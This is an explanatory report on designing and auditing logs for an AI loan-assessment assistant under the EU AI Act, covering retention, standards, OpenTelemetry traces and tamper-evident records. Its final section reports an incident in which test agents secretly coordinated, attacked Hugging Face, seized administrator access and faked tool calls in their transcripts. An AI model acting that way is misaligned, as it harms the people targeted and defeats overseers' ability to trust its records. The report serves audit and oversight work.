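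Article 13 probably comes closest to requiring a unit of measurement. It requires providers to write instructions for use that include specifications for the input data "when appropriate" and, where relevant, explain how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs. The bank would write these instructions for its own staff, and "gross income, euros per year" belongs in them.

### How long to keep records, and who may see them

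Providers must keep automatically generated logs for at least six months under Article 19, and deployers must do the same under Article 26(6). Both duties cover only logs under the company's control. The bank is both provider and deployer, so it would have to keep its 1 March 2028 entries until at least 1 September. If it deleted them then, an applicant who complained in October would find no record of the run.

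Six months is the minimum. The retention period must also suit the system's purpose, and a wrongful refusal can affect someone for much longer than six months. Article 19 also requires financial institutions to keep these logs with the documentation they must keep under financial services law, so the bank's lawyers should check that law for the retention period that the requirements left "to be determined". Data protection law may limit how long the bank can keep the logs.

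Technical documentation must be kept longer. Article 18 still requires providers to keep it available for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Financial institutions again keep it with their other regulatory documentation. The documentation covers the design of the system and its log, but not the log entries. In 2035, a supervisor might be able to read how the bank had designed its log but not find any entries from March 2028.

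The limit to logs "under their control" matters because the vendor has its own records of the model calls. The amended Article 25 requires the bank and the vendor to agree in writing on the information and technical access the bank needs to comply. The Official Journal text adds breaches of this duty to the list of finable offences. The bank can use the agreement to demand that the vendor state the exact model version in every reply and give the bank access to its records after an incident.

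Under Article 21, an authority can make a reasoned request for the documentation that demonstrates compliance and for the logs under the provider's control. For a bank, this authority is normally the national financial supervisor. The amended Article 77 also gives access to bodies that protect fundamental rights. An equality body that suspected the bank of refusing women more often than men could request the records through the supervisor, in accessible language and a machine-readable format. A log full of undefined field names would be hard to provide in that form, so the data dictionary would help here too.

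The AI Office, which enforces parts of the Act for the European Commission, can order a company to keep all data and documents that the Office considers necessary for judging compliance. This power mainly covers systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. It wouldn't cover the loan assistant, because the bank built it on another company's model, so the bank should have its own rule that suspends deletion as soon as someone reports a possible incident.

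### What the refused applicant can ask

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 86* requires the deployer to explain clearly the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's "main elements". The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. Data protection and consumer credit law may do so for some loan applicants.

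In the loan case, if one of the wrongly refused applicants had asked why in the first week, and the bank had replied with the yearly income it had assumed, the applicant would have spotted the mistake at once. "Your income was too low" would have been much less useful, although the bank might claim that it covers the "main elements". *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, holds that explanations must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. By that measure, the bank would have to include the income figure. But Article 86 sets no deadline for the reply, so the explanation could arrive too late to protect later applicants.

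Mahale points out that Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the logging and documentation duties that could support an explanation start only in December 2027. The right to an explanation may have little practical effect before then, however. Article 86 refers to high-risk systems, and the EU also postponed Section 1, which contains the rule that makes the uses in Annex III high-risk. Article 111 also exempts the operators of systems already in service until those systems are significantly redesigned. But lawmakers did not postpone Article 86 itself, and a court might decide that they meant it to have practical effect from the start.

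A second gap will remain after 2027, because none of the three purposes in Article 12 is to explain a decision to the person it affects. A bank could log enough to monitor its assistant and still be unable to tell an applicant which income the assistant had used. The bank should therefore treat Article 86 as a separate source of logging requirements.

### The two standards on logging

Standards are supposed to supply the detail that Article 12 lacks. A European standard can acquire legal weight in four steps:

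1. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards in support of a law. For the AI Act this standardisation request has the number M/613.
2. The standards bodies draft the text and add an "Annex Z", which shows which clause covers which legal requirement.
3. The Commission publishes a reference to the finished standard in the Official Journal. It is then a harmonised standard.
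4. Authorities presume that a system which meets the standard also meets the legal requirements that the standard covers.

Under this presumption of conformity, the bank only has to show that it followed the standard, and an authority that disagrees has to show why this was insufficient. The bank may comply in some other way, but Article 17 then requires it to document how. The presumption covers the Act's technical requirements, such as Article 12, but not Article 86, so an applicant could still complain about a poor explanation.

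The two standards that matter for logs are ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging in AI systems, and its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, which covers logging among other subjects and refers to the international text. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard provides the technical content and the European one provides the Annex Z. Following ISO/IEC 24970 alone would therefore not give the bank a presumption of conformity.

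Neither standard was final when Smith wrote in June 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft that spring, and prEN 18229-1 had reached the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment and vote. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, now refers to "ISO/IEC 24970:2026", which suggests that the international text is complete, but it still lists the European version as a final draft.

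The final draft sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for use with a risk management system, according to its abstract in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. The German engineering association VDE summarises the 2025 draft clause by clause in *EU AI Act* (2025). That draft has three kinds of trigger for a log entry: routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. Entries include timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. The draft is most detailed about errors, for which it lists codes, severity, retries, fallbacks and recovery steps.

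Those error fields would have stayed empty throughout the loan incident, because no component reported an error. The monitoring trigger is more promising. A daily check of the median income would have created an entry on 1 March, but the bank would have had to think of that check itself. The draft provides a sample information model that users can adapt, and prescribes no fixed schema.

According to VDE, prEN 18229-1 distinguishes changes in internal factors, such as data or performance, from changes in external ones, such as users or the environment. It also covers how to use risk management to identify which events to log. The changed income field would presumably count as a data change. Whether the bank's analysts would have listed it beforehand depends on how thorough their hazard analysis was.

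### Who decides what goes into the log

One objection is that each document defers to another on what to log. The Act sets purposes and leaves the detail to standards, while the standardisation request calls for standards that serve the Act's purposes. The international draft then leaves the choice of events largely to the provider's risk management. The bank therefore decides for itself what to record, and a supervisor learns whether it chose well only after something has gone wrong. For agents in particular, Mahale argues that nobody has yet established what the records must contain for an investigator to determine which step caused an outcome.

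The usual defence of Article 12's general wording is that one rule has to fit very different systems. A list written for a loan assistant would be useless for software that marks exams or controls a lift. It would also go out of date, as incident categories do when they are tied to one technology. These are good reasons to keep Article 12 general, but weaker reasons to have no lists for particular uses. The biometric list shows that lawmakers can write one when the use is narrow enough.

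UN Regulation 157 requires cars that can keep their lane without the driver steering to record, among other events, every activation and deactivation of the system, every demand that the driver take over, emergency manoeuvres and detected collisions. Each entry must give the date, the time to the second and, where appropriate, the reason. The software version must also be identifiable. Investigators can therefore expect the same basic facts from every manufacturer.

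Assessing consumer loans is also a narrow use, so a financial regulator could write a comparable list for it. The list would need to specify values and units as well as events. If it required only an entry for each score, refusal, clerk's intervention and system failure, the bank could have complied fully from 1 to 15 March, and every entry would have looked normal. The regulator would have to anticipate that units matter, just as the bank's own analysts would. A purpose-based rule at least obliges the bank to keep looking for risks that no list mentions, so it would probably be better to have a short mandatory list for each use as well as the general duty in Article 12.

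## Designing the log record

The AI Act sets purposes for the bank's log but leaves most of its contents to the bank. The engineers therefore have to decide which fields each entry has and how to link the entries from one application. Sentry's *AI agent observability* describes why a flat list of requests isn't enough. Ordinary monitoring might show that a request succeeded in 4.2 seconds, but not that the agent made five model calls, chose the wrong tool in the third, and accurately summarised the outdated information that the tool returned.

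### One run as a trace

A trace is the linked record of one whole run, and a span is the record of one timed operation within it. Each span includes its own identifier and the identifier of its parent, the span that started it. Software can use these identifiers to rebuild the run as a tree, even if the entries arrive out of order.

Suppose the bank had kept traces on 6 March 2028 but did not yet have the checks that would have stopped the application. The run for the applicant who earns 36,000 euros a year would look like this:

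| Span | Parent | Start | End | Input | Output | Version | Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: whole run | none | 10:14:02.0 | 10:16:31.0 | Application 8841 | Refusal | Baseline 12 | |
| B: model call | A | 10:14:02.1 | 10:14:04.0 | Instructions, application | Request for file 8841 | Model m-0214 | call-1 |
| C: retrieval | A | 10:14:04.1 | 10:14:04.3 | File 8841 | Income 3000, unit not stated | File record 4 | call-1 |
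| D: model call | A | 10:14:04.4 | 10:14:06.9 | Text so far, with the file | Request for a score, income 3000 | Model m-0214 | call-2 |
| E: tool call | A | 10:14:07.0 | 10:14:07.4 | Income 3000, unit not stated, source C | Score | Scoring schema 2 | call-2 |
| F: model call | A | 10:14:07.5 | 10:14:12.0 | Text so far, with the score | Draft: refuse | Model m-0214 | |
| G: approval | A | 10:15:20.0 | 10:16:31.0 | Draft and figures on screen | "Confirm", clerk 17 | Screen layout 3 | |

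Every span also contains the trace identifier, such as 7c1e, which is the run's correlation identifier. The bank's software sends it with each request so that the file service and the scoring service can copy it into their own logs. Call identifiers match each request to its execution. For example, "call-2" links the request the model wrote in span D to the tool call in span E.

An engineer reading down the output column can rule out a copying error by the model within a minute, because the file service's reply already contained the 3,000. The file record is still at version 4 because nobody updated the version number when the meaning changed, but "unit not stated" shows the engineer what is missing.

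The bank's software started every operation, so spans B to G are all children of A, and the tree doesn't connect the income in C with the draft in F. The source field in span E supplies part of that connection, but an investigator will need such links between all the steps to trace the refusal to its cause.

### The OpenTelemetry conventions

If the bank invented its own field names, its monitoring tools and its vendor's records would need translating. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, provides a common format for traces and other operational data, along with "semantic conventions", which are agreed names and meanings for the fields. The format alone is not enough. Wang (2026) points out in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that two teams can both produce valid OpenTelemetry data and still disagree about what a model call is.

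Model, tool and agent spans cover most of the loan run. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the model and tool spans, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds the agent span.

| Span | In the loan run | Normally recorded | Recorded only by choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent (`invoke_agent`) | A | Agent's name, identifier and version; conversation identifier | Messages |
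| Model (`chat`) | B, D, F | Vendor, model requested, model that replied, settings, token counts | Instructions, messages, tool definitions |
| Tool (`execute_tool`) | C, E | Tool's name and description, call identifier | Arguments, result |

The conventions also define a retrieval span for searches of document collections, but a lookup of one applicant's file fits the tool span better.

The last column contains what an investigator of the loan case would most want. OpenTelemetry advises software makers not to record this content by default because it is sensitive and often large. It can be expensive to store and subject to privacy rules, and a company may want to let fewer people see it than the rest of the trace. These are good reasons, but if a bank kept the default settings, its ten days of traces would not include any incomes.

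The bank also has to be stricter than the conventions about the model version. The conventions distinguish the model that the software requested from the one that generated the response. In OpenTelemetry's example, the software requests "gpt-4" and the response comes from "gpt-4-0613". Only the second name identifies the exact model. The conventions recommend recording it, but the bank should require it and treat a blank as a fault.

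Some of what the bank needs has no field at all. The tool span has none for the version of the tool's schema or the unit of a figure, and OpenTelemetry's list of standard operations doesn't include a person's approval. The bank can add its own fields under its own prefix. Span E might then read:

```json
{
  "trace_id": "7c1e",
  "span_id": "E",
  "parent_span_id": "A",
  "name": "execute_tool score_applicant",
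  "start": "2028-03-06T10:14:07.0+01:00",
  "end": "2028-03-06T10:14:07.4+01:00",
  "attributes": {
    "gen_ai.operation.name": "execute_tool",
    "gen_ai.tool.name": "score_applicant",
    "gen_ai.tool.call.id": "call-2",
    "bank.log_schema": "7",
    "bank.baseline": "12",
    "bank.tool_schema": "scoring 2",
    "bank.income.value": 3000,
    "bank.income.unit": "not stated",
    "bank.income.source": "span C, income",
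    "bank.income.schema_version": "file record 4",
    "bank.content_ref": "store/5b90"
  }
}
```

The identifiers are shortened (a real trace identifier has 32 characters). The four income fields make up the Figure Record from the requirements, and the last field holds the address of the full request and reply.

### A standard still in development

OpenTelemetry's overview, *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems*, gives the conventions' status as "Development" and describes a stable version as still to come. A later notice, *Moved*, states only that the conventions now have a separate repository. Some accounts say the conventions were stabilised in June 2026, but OpenTelemetry's own pages don't support this.

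The definitions moved to a new repository in June. According to Wang, version 1.42.0 of the core conventions marked the old definitions as deprecated because of the move, and the new repository labels its contents "Development". The repository had no official release as of 21 August. Rubinlake's *OpenTelemetry for GenAI Observability* also found no tagged release. On 8 October, Fngi (2026), in *Day 29｜展望：OpenTelemetry GenAI 語意慣例的下一步與生態系演進*, still described the conventions as not yet stable. The bank can use them but should expect names to change.

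OpenTelemetry's field names have changed before. Greptime (2026) lists the revisions, including the replacement of `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name` in version 1.37. Fngi warns that after such an update, a dashboard that filters on an old name may silently miss some of the data. This is the reverse of the loan error, since the name changes while the meaning stays the same. Logs are likely to mix old and new names, because OpenTelemetry asks makers of older logging software to keep the old names by default until users opt in to the new ones.

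The bank should therefore store the version of its log schema in every entry, as span E does, and translate the names vendors use into its own at a single point. It can also check the resulting entries automatically. In OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), AI agents write logging code for new frameworks, a tool called Weaver checks the resulting records against the conventions, and engineers review the code.

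### AgentTrace's three surfaces

AgentTrace is a logging package for AI agents that divides records by the part of the system they describe. As AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026), in *AgentTrace*, explain, it has three "surfaces":

- The operational surface covers the agent's own functions, with their arguments, results and duration. In the loan run, this would include the function that sends the scoring request.
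- The cognitive surface covers prompts, model outputs and any reasoning text the model writes. Whether such text reflects what produced the output is a separate problem.
- The contextual surface covers exchanges with outside systems, such as databases and web services. The file service's reply belongs here.

All entries share a few fields, including an identifier, the surface, the time, and the trace and span identifiers. These let a reader start from a prompt and find the database query that came before it. The package wraps an agent's functions at runtime, so engineers don't have to rewrite the agent. It can also export its records as OpenTelemetry spans, so a bank could use it alongside OpenTelemetry.

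Two of AgentTrace's design choices would be wrong for the loan assistant. It stores summaries of a function's arguments and results, and a summary could leave out the income. It also never lets a logging failure interrupt the agent, which makes sense for a research assistant, but the bank requires the loan assistant to withhold a scoring request until the log store has confirmed the Figure Record. AgentTrace would record the clerk's approval only if the approval passed through one of the agent's functions or a monitored connection, and it probably wouldn't record what was on the screen.

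There is little evidence on how well these designs work. AlSayyad and colleagues claim that AgentTrace adds minimal overhead and supports reliable attribution of failures, but they report no measurements of either. For the conventions, OpenTelemetry (2026) keeps compliance reports on Python reference implementations. Those reports can show whether software produces the agreed fields, but not whether the fields help anyone find a fault. The bank could test this by planting the same fault in two copies of the assistant, one with the default log and one with the bank's own log, and measuring how long engineers take to find it in each.

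### Full text and samples

OpenTelemetry describes three ways to handle content: omit it, store it on the spans, or store it elsewhere and put references on the spans. It considers storing content on the spans best suited to cases such as testing, and recommends references for production systems with sensitive data or large volumes.

References suit the bank because they let it keep the text in a store with stricter access and save each text only once. Each model call contains the text of the calls before it, so a log with full text on every span would hold the same instructions and the same file three times per run.

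However, a reference must point to a saved copy, because the live file may have changed since the run. OpenTelemetry has not yet settled on a standard format for these references, so the bank has to define its own, preferably with a hash of the text to reveal later changes.

The cost of keeping everything is small. Suppose a run produces 12 events of 4 kB each and 250 kB of text. The 12 events are the seven spans in the table plus five smaller entries for the check of the file record, the check of the scoring request, the display of the draft, the clerk's grant and the recorded decision. The daily total for 400 runs is:

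- Events: 400 × 12 × 4 kB = 19.2 MB
- Text: 400 × 250 kB = 100 MB
- Total: 119.2 MB

Over 183 days, the six months that the AI Act requires, this comes to about 22 GB, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The actual total would be closer to 16 GB because the bank processes loans only on working days. Even ten years of daily runs would take about 435 GB.

So the bank would save almost nothing by recording only a sample of its runs. But a service with a million runs a day, at the same 298 kB per run, would produce 298 GB a day and about 55 TB in 183 days, not counting backup copies.

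Sampling also protects privacy, since the bank can't leak a record it never made. Recording one run in ten would have been enough to detect the loan error, because the bank would have had 40 incomes from 1 March, and a drop to a twelfth would have stood out. But that sample would contain only about 18 of the 180 wrongful refusals, and the bank would have no record of the rest. A system that decides about individuals should record every decision, while one that answers questions about opening hours can record only a sample.

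Sampling runs by outcome doesn't change this. Many systems keep every run that ends in an error and a fraction of the rest, but none of the loan runs ended in an error. If the bank instead kept only refusals, it would have no approvals to compare them with, and the same mistake could as easily have led the system to approve bad loans.

### Personal data

EU data protection law requires companies to hold no more personal data than they need for their purposes. But leaving any part of an applicant's file out of the log could make it harder to reconstruct how the system produced a draft, because that part might have affected it.

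The conflict shrinks if the bank minimises data before the model receives it. If the file service leaves out the applicant's marital status and phone number, neither the model nor the log contains them, and the log is still a complete record of the model's input. If the bank deletes those fields only from the log, the model still receives them but the investigator can't see them, which makes it harder to check an applicant's suspicion that her marital status counted against her.

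Some sensitive text will remain, such as payslips and letters about an illness. Keeping it means the bank holds private details about thousands of people in case of an incident that may never happen. But an applicant can't easily contest a refusal if the bank has deleted what it was based on. For loan decisions, the case for keeping the text seems stronger, provided the bank limits who can read it and for how long.

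The bank should keep traces in one store and full text in a second, restricted store. Each trace would then identify the applicant only by a random case number instead of 8841, and the restricted store would hold the list that matches case numbers to names. Engineers could still monitor the median income, and the bank could delete one applicant's text without leaving gaps in the traces. However, the bank would have to maintain a second system, and if it lost the list, it could no longer use the traces to investigate individual complaints. The traces also wouldn't be anonymous, because a date, a branch and an unusual income may identify someone in a small town.

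**Retention.** Because the bank stores traces and text separately, it can set a different retention period for each, provided both are at least six months. A long period is easier to justify for traces because they reveal less. But the bank can fully reconstruct a case only until the shorter period ends. If the text has been deleted, the trace can show that the assistant used an income of 3,000, but not whether a payslip in the same file contradicted it. The rule that suspends deletion after a suspected incident has to cover both stores.

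**Access.** The engineers on duty need the traces every day but rarely need the full text. Investigators need the text of particular cases, and the bank should record each time somebody opens one and why. Traces may also leave the bank. In October 2026 Anthropic added a public beta feature that sends traces from its platform directly to customers' monitoring tools (Smith, 2026, *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*). If an outside firm runs the monitoring tool, that firm also holds the applicants' data. Wang stresses that OpenTelemetry doesn't settle such matters, so the bank needs a policy before it starts including the full text in traces.

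**Redaction.** Software can remove private details before it stores the text or each time somebody views it. Removing them before storage is safer if the store leaks, but it can't be undone, and a filter may remove too much. For example, a filter that masks every number to hide account numbers would also mask the 3,000. The stored text would also differ from what the model received, so nobody could use it for a faithful rerun. For the restricted store, the bank should therefore redact on viewing, except for passwords and access keys, which it should remove before storage because no investigation needs them. In either case, a label such as "account number removed" is better than a gap.

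### What a faulty log looks like

Most faults in a log don't produce an error message, so engineers have to know what to look for.

A missing model version is easy to spot if the field is blank. If the software has filled in "latest" or the model name it requested, the only sign may be an unexplained change in the assistant's behaviour while every recorded version stayed the same.

Unsynchronised clocks make effects appear before their causes. If the file service's clock is three seconds slow, its log will put the lookup in span C at 10:14:01.1, almost a second before the run began. An error that large is obvious, but a clock that is wrong by a tenth of a second may only swap two neighbouring steps, and the resulting order looks plausible. The bank should synchronise its clocks and match entries by identifier, using times only as a check.

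Truncated content can look complete. OpenTelemetry lets software shorten long messages while keeping their structure valid, so a shortened message still passes a format check. If a detail such as income came after the cut, an investigator might conclude that the model never received it. Many texts with exactly the same length, such as 4,096 characters, suggest truncation. The remedy is to store the original length beside each text, with a field that marks whether the software shortened it.

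Identifiers most often get lost when work passes from one component to another. Suppose the bank has another firm's agent check payslips. According to Business Tech Navigator, each agent should pass the trace identifier to the next in a message header called `traceparent`. OpenTelemetry's conventions for the Model Context Protocol also provide for this. If the second agent ignores the header and starts its own trace, the bank gets two traces that both look normal, although the first stops at the handover and the second starts with a payslip that isn't linked to a loan application. A daily count of traces that don't start with a loan application would reveal the break.

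The clerk's approval is a likely place for the same fault, even without a second agent. A clerk may open the draft in a different program an hour after the model wrote it, when the software that ran the assistant has finished. The bank has to save the trace identifier with the draft so that the screen's software can record it in span G. Otherwise the trace ends at the draft, and the confirmation is recorded in another log under the clerk's name, with only the time as a clue to which of the day's 400 drafts it belongs to.

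## Checking that a log is complete and unaltered

Lost identifiers and cut-off texts are accidents, but a bank facing 180 complaints also has a motive to alter entries in its log or leave some out. An auditor therefore has to check both integrity, which means that nobody altered the recorded entries, and completeness, which means that the log has an entry for every event. Engineers have good tools for checking integrity, but those tools can't reveal an event that nobody recorded.

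### Hash chains, signatures and checkpoints

Hashes, the short codes that change when the data change, can link the entries of a log into a chain. The software computes each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash before it:

h₁ = hash(entry 1)
h₂ = hash(entry 2, h₁)
h₃ = hash(entry 3, h₂)

Suppose entry 2 contains the income of 3,000, and an engineer later changes it to 36,000. An auditor who recomputes the chain gets different hashes from h₂ onward. But the method of computing hashes is public, so the engineer can also recompute the hashes and leave the chain consistent.

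To make this harder, the software signs each hash with a secret key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. An engineer without the secret key can't sign the new hashes, but the bank's own logging team has the key, so it could rewrite the whole log and sign it again.

To address that, the bank sends its latest hash every evening to an outside party, such as its auditor or a public timestamping service, as a checkpoint. The hash reveals nothing about the applicants. If the bank later rewrites an entry from 6 March, the chain no longer leads to the hash that the outside party received that evening. The bank can still rewrite undetected whatever it has logged since the last checkpoint, so hourly checkpoints are better than daily ones.

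| What happens to the log | What reveals it |
|---|---|
| Someone edits an entry but not the hashes after it | The hash chain |
| Someone without the key edits an entry and recomputes the chain | The signatures |
| The team with the key rewrites an old entry and signs again | The outside checkpoint |
| The team with the key deletes entries made since the last checkpoint | Only another party's record |
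| The software never writes an entry, or writes a false one | Only another party's record |

Kainan and Hershman (2026), who propose a signed-log product for the software company JFrog in *Agentic process evidence*, concede the point in the last row of the table. They write that a valid signature shows who produced a record, but not that the record includes every relevant fact or that its contents are true.

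### Comparing the log with a second record

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a hash chain on aider, a program that language models use to edit code. They made aider's harness omit the model's reply from the log in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in 14 others. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

Logs also lose content even when nobody tampers with them. SWE-agent, another coding program, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and records neither it nor the rejection. For this or one other reason, the logs of 19 of 28 runs had gaps, with no sign that anything was missing. Dai and colleagues also audited 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

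Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second record. When Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 logs, a Claude model detected 49% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. A Gemini model detected 85% but wrongly flagged 42% of the originals, so its flags were weak evidence of alteration.

Their remedy is a separate program, outside the harness's control, that records everything passing between the harness and the model, as well as the processes started and files changed. Software then compares this record with the harness's log. Items found only in the outside record were omitted from the log, and items found only in the log were invented or changed. In a test with rules fixed beforehand, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. The model's provider had also stored all 708 model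 calls from those runs, and its copies matched the outside record exactly. The bank could likewise compare its trace with the vendor's copies and with the scoring service's log.

Matching records are good evidence of what the components exchanged, but they can't establish that the information was right. In one experiment, a program changed failed test results into passes before either the model or the log received them. The record of model traffic contained the same false results, and only the record of the test process exposed them. In the loan case, the file service sent 3,000 on 1 March, so the bank's trace, the vendor's copy and the scoring service's log would all show 3,000, whether or not that figure was right.

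The tests covered only coding tasks of up to seven minutes, in an environment run by a single operator. The loan assistant's runs are short and nearly fixed, so they should be easier to compare.

### Fixing the claim before reading the records

An auditor with two records still has to decide what would count as a failure. If the bank defines "reviewed" only after it has seen the gaps in its log, it can choose a definition under which they don't count as failures. Zhao therefore borrows from assurance engagements, in which a practitioner checks an organisation's statement against suitable criteria. Zhao fixes four things before anyone reads a record: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed to settle the claim and who writes each, and the decision rule.

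A claim that every action met a policy can then receive one of three verdicts:

- Contradicted: the records establish at least one violation. If the violation is a missing grant, the grant log must be complete for the relevant period.
- Supported: the evidence shows that the records cover every action and that each action met the policy.
- Undecidable: anything else. The auditor then names the missing record.

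Zhao's constructed case again involves the agent that emails documents. The firm claims that "a person approves every external email". Zhao narrows this claim to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. The firm's policy requires each of these emails to have an approved grant for its recipient and attachment. The auditor has the agent's log, the grant log and the log of the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through.

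| Email | Agent log | Grant log | Gateway log | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | Names a grant | Approval for the same recipient and attachment | Delivered four seconds after the approval, same hash | Met the policy |
| tx-23 | Confirmation in the chat window, no grant | Complete, no matching grant | Delivered | Violated the policy |
| tx-31 | No grant, no correlation identifier | Lost for that hour | Delivered | Undecidable |
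| Fourth email | No entry | No matching grant | Delivered from an account that people may also use | Undecidable |

Only email tx-23 contradicts the claim. Without it, the claim could not be decided because of the last two rows. We can't call tx-31 a violation, because the grant may have existed and been lost with the log. The agent may have sent the fourth email by an unlogged route, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the account. The agent's log is signed and chained, and it verifies despite the missing entry.

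Zhao derives three conditions that a claim about an agent must meet before an auditor can call it supported:

- Coverage: evidence from outside the audited team must rule out an unrecorded violation.
- Authorisation: where the policy requires approval, an independent record must show that a person approved the details that matter, such as the recipient.
- Completeness as well as integrity: signatures, chains and checkpoints on the submitted entries can't replace coverage.

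The proof compares two possible versions of March. In one, the agent sent only approved emails. In the other, it also sent an unapproved email and didn't log it. An auditor who reads only the agent's log sees the same evidence in both versions, so any decision rule must give the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in the second version and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the verdict must be "undecidable". Signing the log doesn't help, because the signed entries are the same in both versions.

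The proof assumes that the audited team may omit actions but never invents any, and that the independent records are accurate. Relaxing the first assumption would only make support harder to reach. The second is more doubtful, because Zhao counts a log as independent if another team in the same firm runs it, and one director may oversee both teams.

### "A clerk reviewed every refusal"

After 15 March the bank might well make this claim to its supervisor. No log can record a review as such, so the bank has to replace the word with something that leaves evidence:

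- Policy: review rule 4, version 2. A refusal may take effect only under a grant that names the application and the draft's hash. The assigned clerk must approve the grant after the draft and the income have been on screen for at least 30 seconds.
- Actions and period: all refusals posted from 1 to 14 March 2028.
- Records and writers: the trace (the assistant's software), the grants (the authorisation server), the display times (the screen's software) and the posted letters (an outside mailing firm).
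- Decision rule: Zhao's three verdicts.

Suppose the mailing firm posted 980 refusals. The auditor starts from the firm's list instead of the bank's trace, and looks for a grant and a display time for each letter. If any letter has no grant and the grant log is complete, the claim is contradicted. If every grant matches but the display times for 9 March are missing, the claim is undecidable. If everything matches, the claim is supported, provided that the screen is run by a different team from the assistant's. Otherwise the only evidence for the 30 seconds comes from the team under audit. The auditor should also account for all 4,000 applications, in case the bank refused someone without sending a letter.

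The claim could be supported even though 180 of the refusals were wrong. For application 8841, the draft was on screen for 71 seconds before the clerk confirmed it. The log can't show whether the clerk compared the income with a payslip or understood what the confirmation meant. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about people who override a model's decision, because trace data look the same whether the override was substantive or ceremonial.

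The bank can get indirect evidence by adding test drafts that contain known errors to the clerks' work and counting how many the clerks catch. If the clerks confirmed 30 of 50 such drafts, the check would be weak. But the bank couldn't conclude from this that the clerk had overlooked the income in application 8841.

### When each organisation holds a part

If the bank brings in another firm's agent to check payslips, the bank, the model vendor, the scoring service and the payslip firm will each hold part of the evidence about one refusal. Solozobov calls this evidence fragmentation. Each agent keeps its own context, nobody coordinates the clocks, and the record formats and retention periods differ.

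Suppose the bank keeps its logs for six months, the payslip firm for 90 days and the vendor for 30. If an applicant who was refused on 6 March complains on 20 June, the payslip firm and the vendor will already have deleted their records, even though nobody tampered with anything and each firm followed its own rules. The bank can show what the payslip agent returned, but not which payslip the agent read.

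Solozobov rated how much of the necessary evidence different types of system produce without extra logging. Systems that follow fixed rules fully supplied five of the six kinds of evidence, while systems of several cooperating agents fully supplied none. The ratings are one author's judgements, not measurements, and they exclude simple agents with a fixed set of tools. The loan assistant is such an agent today, but adding the payslip agent would make it more like the multi-agent systems, which were rated worst.

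Kainan and Hershman propose one signed statement per outcome that lists the log of every contributing session with its hash. The bank could apply this idea by asking each partner to return the hash of its log entry along with its answer. The hash reveals nothing confidential, but the bank could use it to detect whether the partner later handed over an altered entry. If the partner had deleted the entry, the hash would at least be evidence that one had existed. The contract would still need to set a common retention period.

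### The records of the July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI ran cybersecurity tests in which each agent was required to work alone. But many of the agents communicated through an improvised message board, and hundreds took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, organisations that study risks from AI, examine the records on its premises for six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is the most detailed public example of reconstructing agents' behaviour from logs.

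The investigators had a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of single agents' actions and reasoning text. They searched the transcripts for the board's name and found roughly 1,200 agents that had used it. They then used a language model to identify about 700 agents in the transcripts that had joined the attack. They matched messages to the agents that wrote and read them to reconstruct how the agents had worked together. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so to work out the order of events, the investigators looked for moments when an agent had seen the current time, such as in a web server's reply, and assumed the actions in between were evenly spaced. The estimated times were mostly accurate, but too coarse to order two steps that happened seconds apart.

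OpenAI at first supplied only about 285 transcripts, which it selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test whether these were enough, the investigators searched them for the writers of messages on the board. They could trace three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI later traced six of the 15, and its own larger sample suggested that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

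OpenAI then supplied a broader set of transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. This time, the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action and six more to a likely writer. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in this set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. That is slightly more than the sample supports, because the 95% confidence interval for 99 successes in 100 starts just below 95%. They estimate that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of the activity.

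They could not fill every gap:

- Resets of the agents' workspaces had erased some activity, and some transcripts ended early.
- In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked some tool calls, so that the transcript differed from what had really run. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but could not exclude subtler cases.
- OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. By then agents had gained administrator access to the computers it ran on, so the investigators could not rule out edited or deleted messages.
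- They could not query the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.
- They could not read everything themselves. They delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which made errors and had itself taken part in the incident.

Zhao's verdicts fit this evidence well. A single authentic message contradicts the claim "the agents worked in isolation", but the claim "no agent altered the message board" remains undecidable. The end of the attack is better supported, because Hugging Face reports that it cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and OpenAI's transcripts match this report.

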